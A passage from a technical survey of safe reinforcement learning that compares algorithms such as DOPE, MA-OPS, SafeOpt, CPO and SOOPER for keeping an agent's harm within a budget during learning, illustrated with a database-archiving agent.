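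Uncertainty about where actions lead accounts for 25 of the 26 units of $\beta$, and so for almost all of the wait. If the agent knew the transition probabilities, only one unit would remain, and it could leave the baseline after about 4,300 episodes. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) assumes this knowledge. Its example is a Mars rover whose movements are known but whose terrain has unknown hazards. The algorithm, C-UCRL, starts each episode by running the baseline for a fixed time, then runs a learned policy for a time that grows from one episode to the next. By the hundredth episode, the baseline has taken up only 2 percent of all steps. C-UCRL satisfies the constraints throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$, but its regret bound grows as the 3/4 power of the number of steps, which is faster than the square root.

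The long wait is also odd because the agent knows from the start that the baseline averages 0.2 harmful steps per episode. It collects millions of episodes only to confirm this with a general-purpose formula. Even a policy that does harm at all five steps could run in one episode in six without exceeding the budget of 1, since $\tfrac16 \times 5 + \tfrac56 \times 0.2 = 1$.

### Tighter estimates

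*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it stayed on the baseline policy for very long stretches. The paper's own algorithm, Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, is optimistic about the environment as well as the reward. It considers every set of transition probabilities consistent with the data and picks the policy and environment that together give the highest optimistic reward while keeping the pessimistic cost within budget. The cost estimate is pessimistic enough to offset the optimism about the environment, so the safety guarantee still holds. The regret bound falls by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

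One test of the algorithms DOPE and OptPess-LP simulates a media player that receives data over a fast or a slow service. The agent tries to keep the player's buffer from emptying, but may use the fast service for at most five of ten steps on average. In 20 runs, neither algorithm exceeded this limit, whereas an algorithm that estimates its fast-service use optimistically exceeded it substantially. DOPE's regret soon slowed to square-root growth. OptPess-LP had not explored enough by then, and its regret was still growing linearly.

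DOPE's confidence term also shrinks faster when an action's outcome is predictable. In the small example, the baseline that always follows one path would pass DOPE's test after about 34,000 episodes instead of 2.9 million. But the algorithm sets the length of its baseline-only phase in advance from a general bound, so that phase may last longer than 34,000 episodes.

A tighter regret bound does not always let learning start sooner. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents DOPE+, an algorithm that reduces DOPE's bound by another factor of $\sqrt{H}$. When the slack is a fixed share of the episode length, the new bound is within a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$ of the best that any algorithm can achieve, even without safety constraints. Yet the constants in the proof are so large that, in the small example, no policy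 would pass the pessimistic test within 10 million episodes. These bounds describe how regret grows in the long run, so an operator who wants to know when learning will start has to put numbers into the formulas.

### When nobody knows a safe policy

Without a safe policy to start from, the agent may exceed the budget while it searches for one. The size of the overrun depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose the budget is 1 per night and an agent uses 2 on odd nights and 0 on even ones. Its soft violation, which is the net overrun, returns to zero every second night. Its hard violation, which adds up only the overruns on nights above budget, keeps growing by 1 every two nights. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that a bound on hard violation implies one on soft violation, but not the reverse. Hard violation is the better measure for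 a database, because a night under budget doesn't restore records lost the night before.

OptPess-PrimalDual, Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, needs to know only that a policy with positive slack exists and what that policy's cost is. It multiplies safety cost by a penalty weight and picks the policy with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty. The weight rises when the estimated cost exceeds the budget and falls when the estimate is below it. Unlike OptPess-LP, the algorithm is optimistic about the costs of individual actions. It is cautious in aiming for a budget tighter than the real one, by a margin that shrinks over time. The agent exceeds the real budget early in learning and stays below it later.

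The fixed limit that Liu and colleagues prove applies only to the net overrun, and it is too large to rule out any overrun in a realistic number of episodes. In the small example, where the safe policy has a cost of 0.2, the margin takes about 1.3 billion episodes to shrink to half the slack. The limit allows an overrun of up to 4 in each of those episodes, or more than 5 billion in total.

Even this approach fails if no policy has positive slack. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives an algorithm for this case whose regret and hard violation both grow with the square root of the number of episodes. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) loosens the budget slightly if the designer accepts small overruns and tightens it otherwise.

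Some recent results cover problems with too many states to count, but with weaker safety guarantees. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), the bounds on regret and violation both grow with the number of rounds to the power 3/4 and contain the factor $1/\Delta$. The algorithm also runs auxiliary episodes to learn a compact description of the environment, and the bounds exclude any harm from these episodes. With five steps per episode, it runs eleven episodes in each round. However, the method in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) adjusts a policy's parameters directly and keeps every policy feasible with high probability, but it needs about 64 times as much data to halve the remaining error.

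### Finding a safer baseline first

The best current bound for agents that start with a safe policy comes from Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. They build on S-OPS, an algorithm from 2025 that uses the weighted coin from the first night. If the baseline costs at most $b$, the budget is $d$ and the new policy's pessimistic cost $w$ is above the budget, S-OPS runs the new policy with probability

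$$\frac{d-b}{w-b}.$$

If the database agent knows nothing about a policy, the policy's pessimistic cost is 50, and the agent can run it on $0.8/49.8$, or 1.6 percent, of nights, as calculated earlier. Once data lower the pessimistic cost to 5, the agent can run the policy on one night in six, and at 1.8 it can do so on one night in two. A coin flip selects the policy for the whole episode, which is simpler than handing control back to the baseline partway through.

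Zuo and Stradi's improvement, MA-OPS, starts by looking for a better policy to fall back on. Suppose the database agent's baseline costs 0.9 because it sends many notices to outdated addresses. A policy that archives records but never sends email would cost nothing and have a slack of 1, the largest possible. MA-OPS mixes promising candidates with the original baseline until it finds a policy that provably has at least half the largest slack, and then uses that policy as the new baseline. Its regret is of the order

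$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{\Delta\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the largest slack that any policy has and factors for the size of the problem are left out. In the example, $1/\rho$ is 1, compared with $1/\Delta = 10$ for the earlier algorithms. A small initial slack now adds only a one-off cost. The result holds even if the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as long as the safety costs follow a fixed distribution.

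Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays within the budget can do better by more than logarithmic factors. To show that the one-off loss is unavoidable, they use two environments that differ only in which of two promising actions is harmful. Until the agent can tell the environments apart, it needs a policy that is feasible in both, which limits the combined probability of the two actions to about $\Delta/\rho$. Each trial provides information in proportion to $\rho^2$, so the agent learns at a rate of about $\Delta\rho$ per episode and needs about $1/(\Delta\rho)$ episodes to find out which action is safe. A baseline with more slack shortens this delay, but better statistical methods can't remove it.

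| Algorithm | What the agent must know at the start | Leading term of the regret bound | Policies over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | a safe baseline and its cost | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\Delta$ | none |
| DOPE | a safe baseline and its cost | $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}/\Delta$ | none |
| DOPE+ | a safe baseline and its cost | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}/\Delta$ | none |
| MA-OPS | a safe baseline and a limit on its cost | $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}/\rho$ | none |
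| OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost of some safe policy, but not the policy | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\Delta$ | some, with a limit on the net total |

"None" in the last column refers to expected cost and holds only with high probability, so any of the five algorithms can still do harm on a particular night.

### Growing a safe region from its edge

If every trial has to be safe, the agent can't offset a risky trial with safer ones, so it needs some reason to believe that an action is safe before taking it. SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) present in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, bases that belief on the assumption that similar choices have similar results. The designer supplies a few choices known to be safe, a minimum acceptable result and a limit on how steeply results can change from one choice to the next.

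Suppose the database's operators want to decide how long a record must lie untouched before the agent archives it. They measure the percentage of owners who are satisfied, which must never fall below 90, and assume that it changes by at most 0.1 points per day of change in the setting. They start at 360 days. Once tests show that at least 96% of owners are satisfied at that setting, the assumption implies that at least 90% would be satisfied at any setting within 60 days of it, so the safe region runs from 300 to 420 days. If tests at 300 days show at least 94%, the region extends down to 260 days, and a result of at least 91% at 260 days extends it to 250.

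SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results at untested settings, with a range of uncertainty for each. Within the safe region, it considers settings that might be the best and settings near the edge that could enlarge the region if they turned out well. It tests whichever of these is the most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds one almost as good as the best it can safely reach. They applied it to film recommendations and to choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. The proof depends on the limit on steepness. If satisfaction could in fact change by 0.2 points a day, a result of 96 at 360 days would not show that 300 days is safe.

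### Why the agent must be able to return

SafeOpt's trials don't affect each other, and OptPess-LP assumes that every episode starts from the same distribution of states. But many real mistakes, such as crashing a helicopter or deleting a record, affect what happens afterward. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore requires that the agent can always get back, and compares this to a skier avoiding a valley with no lift out.

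Under their definition, an exploration policy is safe if there is a return policy such that, whenever somebody recalls the agent, it gets back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. Moldovan and Abbeel show that three simpler definitions fail:

- A list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent uses them. An action with a 1 percent chance of trapping the agent may be acceptable once, but after a hundred uses the agent has only a 37 percent chance of still being free.
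- It isn't enough that a way back exists, because the agent has to know which way it is. If the exit is on the left in one plausible environment and on the right in another, an agent that can't tell them apart may choose wrongly.
- Planning with average probabilities can hide a trap. Suppose an undo command either always works or never does, and both are equally likely. In the averaged model each attempt works half the time, so ten attempts almost certainly succeed. In reality the agent has a 50 percent chance of being stuck for good.

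Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They first compute the best return policy, with a penalty for actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Then they look for the most informative exploration policy that keeps this return policy reliable enough. The method handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells and explored a simulated Martian landscape. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this idea with SafeOpt to produce the rule that Murali and colleagues' rover follows.

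The return requirement and the budget can differ on whether an action is allowed. OptPess-LP would let the database agent delete a few records to learn the effect. If there is no backup, the return requirement forbids even one deletion, however likely it is that nobody needs the record. Taken literally, the requirement also rules out the baseline, because the baseline sends emails and the agent can't unsend them.

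### Getting stuck

A safe region can stop growing before it includes the best choice. In the archiving example, suppose satisfaction is exactly 90 at 250 days, falls to 85 at 200, recovers to 90 at 120 and reaches 99 at 30, because owners who hear about a record within a month still remember whether they need it. The 30-day setting is safe, but SafeOpt never reaches it. The settings in between include unsafe ones, and satisfaction at 250 days leaves no margin for inferring that any shorter setting is safe. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only the best reachable result, and they note that no algorithm with the same information could certify more. Requiring that the agent always be able to return can also rule out the best states, if the agent could not get back from them.

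An average budget doesn't create such gaps. If the baseline and the best policy are both feasible, so is every random mixture of the two, and the agent can move gradually from one to the other without going over budget. This is why Liu and colleagues can measure regret against the best feasible policy rather than just the best reachable one. However, some individual trials do harm. Under SafeOpt's stricter rule, the agent can explore the settings around 30 days only if someone who already knows a safe setting there adds it to the starting set.

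## How are updates to a neural network kept within the feasible set?

OptPess-LP relies on counts, which are of little use to an agent that reads free text. Such an agent usually stores its policy in a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a description of the state and returns a probability for each action. To learn, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates how each weight affects reward and safety cost, and adjusts all the weights slightly, which may move the policy out of the feasible set.

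Keeping every update within the feasible set matters more when the agent learns on a live database, where violations during training also do real harm, than when it learns in a simulator, where only the final policy's violations do.

### Why exact feasibility is lost

The agent can only estimate how much harm a policy causes from the episodes it has run. Suppose an update produces a policy that makes an average of 1.2 harmful calls a night, when the limit is 1. If harmful calls occur independently, the policy has about a one-in-four chance of averaging 1 or less over a 20-night trial and so appearing feasible.

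An update also changes what the agent does in states it didn't visit during the batch, because all states share the network's weights, whereas entries in a table can change independently. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) show this effect in *SafeAdapt* using Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. They trained a safe policy on one map, then retrained it on a second map with the holes in different places. Although the network's input included which map it was on, only 10 percent of episodes were free of falls when they put the retrained policy back on the first map. The policy still chose a safe action in 88 percent of the cells next to a hole, but one unsafe action along the route is enough to cause a fall.

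Estimates of harm also get worse as the policy gets safer. An agent that does harm in one episode in ten provides about 100 examples in 1,000 episodes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percent. If it does harm in one episode in 1,000, the same number of episodes provides about one example, and quite possibly none. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, prove a version of this for estimates of how soon a violation will occur. To address the problem, they train a second policy to cause violations while staying close to the first. When more than 95 percent of recent states look safe, the second policy takes over half of the data collection. This method had fewer violations than competing methods in simulated robot tasks, but using it on a live database would mean running a policy trained to destroy records.

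### Lagrangian methods

Like OptPess-PrimalDual, a Lagrangian method multiplies safety cost by a penalty weight, or price, $\nu$ and subtracts the result from the reward. After each batch it adjusts the price:

$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \nu_k + \alpha\,[J_C(\pi_k) - d]\big).$$

Here $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected safety cost, $d$ is the limit on that cost, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the penalty weight, known as the Lagrange multiplier, changes.

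In the earlier case, deleting a stale record earns 3 points more than archiving it, and 10 in 100 of those records are needed. Archiving becomes the better choice only when the penalty for deleting a needed record exceeds 30. Suppose the penalty starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 1, and the agent deletes forty records a night, four of them needed. Each update then adds 3 to the penalty, which reaches 30 after ten updates. If every update uses twenty nights of data, the agent has by then deleted about 800 needed records, four times what the budget allows.

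The penalty then overshoots, deletion stops, and the penalty drops by 1 per update until deletion is worthwhile again. From then on, the agent deletes in one batch out of four, averaging exactly 1 harmful call a night. Training as a whole therefore appears to meet the budget, although every fourth batch has harmful calls at four times the allowed rate. A neural network changes more gradually, but the penalty's lag causes similar swings.

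*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes the lag in a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle wider than its safe area. The robot roughly met its constraint until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. The Lagrange multiplier then needed to rise faster than its update rule allowed, and constraint violations rose sharply. Lagrangian training usually ended with a policy that met the constraint, which is all the theory guarantees. Setting the initial multiplier to 1,000 prevented violations in two simpler tasks, but it could reduce the reward substantially.

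Keeping the penalty coefficient fixed didn't work either. At 1, the four-legged robot accumulated a very high safety cost, and at 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The method that Achiam and colleagues propose instead, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), checks the predicted cost of an update before making it. From a batch of episodes, it estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$ of each action, which is how much more total reward follows from that action than from the policy's average choice in the same state. It estimates a cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ in the same way. The new policy is the solution to

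$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \le d \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta .$$

The averages are over the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take in them. The first constraint requires the predicted cost of the new policy to stay within the budget. This prediction uses states from the old policy, so it is accurate only for similar policies, and the second constraint therefore limits how much the policy can change. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities differ, and the policies within $\delta$ of the current one form the trust region. With $\delta = 0.01$, an agent that archives half of its records and emails the owners of the rest could move to archiving about 57 percent in one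 update. Each update centers the trust region on the current policy, unlike the penalties that keep a language model near its starting point.

A neural network has too many weights for an exact solution to this problem, so CPO treats reward and cost as linear functions of the weights, solves the simplified problem, and shortens the step until the estimates from the batch satisfy both constraints. If the current policy exceeds the cost limit by so much that the simplified problem has no solution, CPO makes a recovery step that only reduces cost. By then the infeasible policy has run for a batch, whereas Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, can return control to the baseline during an episode.

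Even with exact estimates, the predicted cost can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy resumes. For a trust region of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon_C = 1$, the permitted overrun is

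$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 1}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}400.$$

If each step has a safety cost of at most 1, no policy's discounted total can exceed 100, so the bound excludes no policy. The bound is large mainly because it divides by $(1-\gamma)^2$. This factor reflects that the updated policy's different actions take the agent into states that the old data cover poorly, where costs can accumulate for about a hundred steps. To limit the overrun to 1 with the same $\epsilon_C$, the trust region would have to shrink to about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, and each update would move the weights only about 1/1,400 as far.

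Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that adds a margin for this error to the predicted cost. If the initial policy were feasible and the estimates were exact, this update would keep every policy within the budget. They use the trust region instead because the stricter update might take steps that are too small.

In experiments, CPO kept to its cost limit much more closely than its bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues tested it on a simulated point robot, the four-legged robot and a humanoid, with networks of thousands of weights. The cost followed the limit almost exactly in the two simplest tasks, and CPO enforced the limit approximately throughout training in the others. They also added a safety margin by raising the cost of states from which a learned model predicted that the robot might soon enter an unsafe one, which offset nearly all of the approximation error.

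Safety Gym, a harder benchmark that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, reversed the ranking. In it, simulated robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes among hazards. Lagrangian methods ended near the cost limit, while approximation errors left CPO, which Achiam had also co-developed, above the limit in almost every task.

Later work has changed CPO's update. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2025) reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) aims to return a safe policy whenever the operator stops training, which is a stronger requirement than safety at the end. For problems with a zero budget, *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) reports that existing methods frequently either fail to get violations close to zero or become too cautious. Its update mixes the direction that lowers cost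 with the one that raises reward, and reserves enough of each step to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction.

### Projection methods

A projection method takes a step for reward alone and then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost fits the budget. Suppose the first step produces the weights $\theta'$. With a straight-line prediction of cost, the second step is

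$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta' - \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{\hat J_C(\theta') - d}{\|g\|^2}\Big)\, g ,$$

where $\hat J_C(\theta')$ is the predicted cost and $g$ is its gradient, the direction in the space of weights that raises cost fastest. With a budget of 1 and a predicted cost of 0.9, the second step does nothing. If the predicted cost is 1.3, it moves the weights just far enough for the prediction to fall to 1. That leaves no slack, so any underestimate of the cost puts the new policy over budget.

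Projection can also make use of a starting policy that breaks the constraints, as Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, demonstrate. For example, an experienced clerk might tidy the database quickly but send two notices a night to outdated addresses, which is twice the budget. Copying the clerk would copy the violations, and starting from scratch would waste what the clerk knows. Their algorithm, SPACE, makes each update in three steps:

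1. It takes an ordinary trust-region step towards higher reward.
2. It projects the result onto a region around the clerk's policy.
3. It projects that result onto the policies whose predicted cost is within the budget.

The budget is enforced last, so it takes precedence over imitation. The region around the clerk's policy starts small and grows whenever an update has raised the cost or lowered the reward. It grows more when the policy is farther from the budget. This growth rule is meant to guarantee that the region overlaps the feasible set, which a region of fixed size might never do.

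Yang, Rosca and colleagues tested SPACE on two simulated robot tasks, two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints and a driving task with a human demonstrator. On average, it earned 40 percent more reward than the competing methods, with a tenth as many constraint violations. The convergence proof applies to a simplified problem and doesn't limit the number of violations during training. SPACE also depends on a safety cost that counts the clerk's errors. If that cost left out misdirected notices, the final projection would not correct for them.

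SafeAdapt, Anisimov and colleagues' solution to the Frozen Lake problem, gives a firmer guarantee by projecting the weights themselves. It calculates a range for each weight. As long as all weights stay within their ranges, the network's preferred action is safe in every cell next to a hole. After each update, SafeAdapt moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest end. With this method, all episodes on the first map were free of falls, compared with 60 percent under a softer method that only penalises changes to important weights. All the retrained policies solved the second map.

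The guarantee covers only the first map and assumes the agent always takes its most probable action. During training the agent samples its actions, so it can still pick an unsafe one. Somebody must also specify the unsafe actions in every state, which is feasible for grids of up to 8 by 8 cells but not for a database of free text.

### Logarithmic barriers

A Lagrangian method raises the price of harm after the agent exceeds the budget. A barrier method raises it beforehand, as the slack runs out. It trains the network to maximise

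$$J_R(\theta) + \eta \log\big(d - J_C(\theta)\big),$$

where $J_R$ is expected reward and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. In the gradient, it acts as a price of $\eta/(d - J_C)$ on safety cost. With $\eta = 0.1$, the price is 0.125 when the slack is 0.8, 1 when it is 0.1, and 10 when it is 0.01. A policy over budget has no logarithm, so training must start from a feasible policy.

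A long step could still jump over the barrier. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore analyse an algorithm, LB-SGD, that limits the distance the weights can move in one update to

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{Ma} + 2b}.$$

Here $a$ is a pessimistic estimate of the remaining slack, $b$ is the fastest rate consistent with the data at which the cost could change in the direction of the step, and $M$ limits how quickly that rate can change. If $b$ and $M$ are both 1, the weights can move 0.28 units when the slack is 0.8 but only 0.04 when it is 0.1. As long as the estimates hold, no update can use more than half the remaining slack. A second limit shortens the step further where the barrier curves sharply. $M$ contains the same factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ that makes CPO's bound so large, so a long horizon, which weakens CPO's guarantee, slows LB-SGD down.

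LB-SGD also needs more data near the budget. The number of episodes required for an accurate gradient grows with the fourth power of $1/\text{slack}$, so halving the slack requires 16 times as many. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the total amount of data is of the order $\varepsilon^{-6}$, apart from logarithms and an error that depends on which policies the network can represent. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with the requirements of several Lagrangian methods:

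| Algorithm | Guarantee | Data needed to halve $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD (Lagrangian) | average violation over training is at most of order $\varepsilon$ | 4 times as much |
| C-NPG-PDA (Lagrangian) | average violation over training is zero | 16 times as much |
| RPG-PD (Lagrangian) | final policy is feasible | 16,384 times as much |
| LB-SGD (barrier) | every policy during training is feasible, with high probability | 64 times as much |

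The comparison is rough because the results cover different kinds of policy and two of them (NPG-PD and RPG-PD) assume a simulator that can start from any state. An average violation of zero limits only the net overrun, so it allows the cycle in the deletion example. Keeping every policy feasible requires more data than C-NPG-PDA by a factor of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, or about 100 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

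LB-SGD's safety proof assumes that, for any policy near the budget limit, some change to the weights moves the policy away from the limit at a minimum rate. Without that assumption, the policy can drift so close to the limit that LB-SGD needs an extreme amount of data. The proof that the agent finds a near-optimal policy also requires a condition that common network policies stop meeting as their choices become nearly deterministic. This could be a problem for the database agent, because its best policy probably never deletes certain kinds of record.

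In Ni and Kamgarpour's experiments on a small grid world, LB-SGD stayed feasible without any tuning of the step size. RPG-PD and an earlier barrier method with a fixed step size also stayed feasible, but only after manual tuning. On a live system, tuning by trial and error may cause the violations that the method is supposed to prevent.

### Starting outside the feasible set

A network with random initial weights may violate the constraints from the first episode. Two algorithms from 2026 gradually reduce such violations. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) solve for a better policy without requiring that a network can represent it, and then train the network to copy the solution. They prove that the solutions move towards the feasible set.

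MPO, an older algorithm for problems without constraints, has the same two stages. According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MPO first multiplies each action's current probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value and $\beta$ controls the size of the change, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are only two actions, both equally likely, and one has a $Q$ that is higher by $\beta$, its probability rises from 50 to 73 percent. The network then learns to reproduce these probabilities.

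Mattick and colleagues report that their approach makes training more stable, especially early on, when the agent doesn't yet know where the constraints lie. Even their simplest algorithm matched or outperformed highly tuned competing algorithms. The theory guarantees only convergence to the feasible set, so policies run before then may still violate the constraints.

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines CPO's trust region with a penalty. Its algorithm, FCPO, lets the predicted cost exceed the budget but subtracts $\sigma$ times the overrun from the predicted reward. Every policy in the trust region is then allowed, so the update has a solution even when all of them are over budget. If $\sigma$ is large enough, the penalised problem has the same best policy as the constrained one.

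Sun and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, an infeasible policy's overrun never grows and a feasible policy improves without leaving the feasible set. The practical version takes longer steps by dropping the error margins that the proof relies on. Its worst-case bound has the same error term as CPO's, so the bound would also allow an overrun of about 1,400 in the earlier example.

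They tested FCPO on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym. The table gives the mean cost of the final policies; the limit was 25. CPPOPID, the Lagrangian method in the comparison, sets its penalty weight from the current overrun, the accumulated overrun and how fast the overrun is changing.

| Task | CPO | CPPOPID | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
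| Point robot, circle | 15.0 | 46.9 | 13.7 |
| Car, circle | 64.7 | 35.0 | 16.1 |
| Point robot, goal | 26.5 | 28.6 | 29.8 |
| Car, goal | 30.3 | 24.6 | 31.4 |
| Ant | 14.3 | 30.0 | 17.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 21.0 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 26.7 | 23.2 | 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 0.2 | 36.5 | 5.9 |

FCPO met the limit in six tasks, CPO in four and CPPOPID in three. (CPO's result for the car in the circle task is identical to another method's in every digit, so one of the two is probably a copying error.) FCPO also earned the most reward in every task, including 147 for the swimmer, compared with 39 for CPO. In the two goal tasks, where the obstacles change from one episode to the next, FCPO exceeded the limit at all four values of $\sigma$ that Sun and colleagues tried, from 5 to 40.

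The averages also hide individual failures. For the point robot in the circle task, FCPO's cost had a mean of 13.7 and a standard deviation of 23. Costs can't be negative, so the standard deviation could be that large only if some runs exceeded 25.

During the 10 million training steps, CPO rarely exceeded the limit after an initial period, while CPPOPID alternated between meeting and violating it. FOCOPS, a faster relative of CPO, had some episodes with costs above 100. FCPO's training was smoother and varied less between runs. But the policies in the table behave differently than they did during training, because they always take the most probable action instead of sampling. In the point robot's circle task, FCPO's reward was about 47 during training and 96 in the final test. A low final cost is therefore weak evidence that the agent did little harm while learning.

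## When should control return to the baseline?

Methods that constrain each policy update still let some policies exceed the limit on harm, because the agent must run a policy to measure how much harm it does. Other methods supervise an unproven policy as it acts. Before each action, a program predicts how much harm could follow. If the predicted harm is too high, the program replaces the action or gives control to a trusted baseline policy.

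### The condition for a valid takeover

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and its fallback policy brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs $20^2/(2\times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. If a program checks the distance every half second and finds the car 30 metres from the wall, it has to hand control to the fallback policy immediately. The car still has room to stop, but by the next check it will be 20 metres away, and braking will no longer prevent a crash.

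The baseline should take over while it can still keep the rest of the episode safe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) states this condition formally. Let $D$ be the set of states from which a fallback controller can always avoid unsafe states. The learner may take an action only if every state that could follow is in $D$. An agent that starts in $D$ then never leaves it, because the program replaces any action that might lead outside $D$ with one that doesn't.

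The database agent's baseline meets this condition before a deletion, but not afterwards if somebody needed the record and there is no backup. It can also fail the condition before any harm occurs. If the learner schedules a bulk deletion for midnight and the baseline has no tool to cancel it, handing over control at eleven is too late.

If actions have uncertain outcomes, the strict condition can rule out almost every action. Many methods instead limit the probability or expected amount of harm.

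### SOOPER's switching rule

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, applies the condition to an average budget. Before the learner takes action $a_t$ at step $t$, the algorithm computes

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau} c(s_\tau,a_\tau) \;+\; \gamma^{t}\,\bar Q_C(s_t,a_t).$$

The sum is the safety cost so far in the episode. $\bar Q_C$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action now and following the baseline from then on. If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget, the learner acts. Otherwise the baseline takes over and keeps control until the episode ends.

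Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The agent is choosing its second action ($t=1$), so the prediction is discounted once. If the predicted cost is 4, the total is $6 + 0.9\times 4 = 9.6$, which is within the budget, so the learner may act. A predicted cost of 5 would raise the total to $6 + 0.9\times 5 = 10.5$, and the baseline would take over.

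Discounting makes the rule more lenient later in an episode. At the eleventh action, a predicted cost of 5 adds 1.7 to the total. With the same discount factor, a record that the database agent destroys at its fiftieth call would count 0.6 percent as much as one it destroys at its first. The company would therefore need a discount factor much closer to 1.

SOOPER simulates the baseline in its single best model of the environment and adds a penalty to each step's cost, in proportion to the model's uncertainty at that step. It does this because finding the worst case over all plausible models would take too much computation. In the theory, the penalty contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. As the agent collects data, the uncertainty shrinks, so the learner can keep control for longer.

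### Practising in a model

The learner trains in the learned model between real episodes. A simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the baseline, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's future reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 3 before triggering the baseline, whose estimated future reward is 4, while a longer route earns 9 without triggering it. The learner chooses the longer route because 9 is more than the shortcut's total of 7. The learner needs no separate constraint on harm, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it.

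The early endings were necessary. When Wendl and colleagues removed them, the learner could not detect that its actions triggered the baseline, and costs stayed high in the two tasks they tested. With early endings, the learner triggered the baseline less and less often.

As in the optimistic algorithms for small problems, the learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Even when such a state yields little reward, visiting it can lower the pessimistic cost estimates of other policies and so allow the learner to use the best one.

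### What the theorems guarantee

Wendl and colleagues' first theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the combination of learner and baseline stays within the budget in every episode, on average over chance events. It rests on these assumptions:

- Random disturbances are Gaussian, independent of each other and simply added to the next state.
- The next state, the reward and the safety cost all change gradually with the state and action, and the designer knows the maximum rates.
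- The environment is smooth enough for observations in one state to be informative about similar states, with a known limit on its complexity.
- The set of plausible models contains the real environment with high probability.
- The baseline is within the budget in every plausible model, and from any state it causes no more harm than the best feasible policy would.

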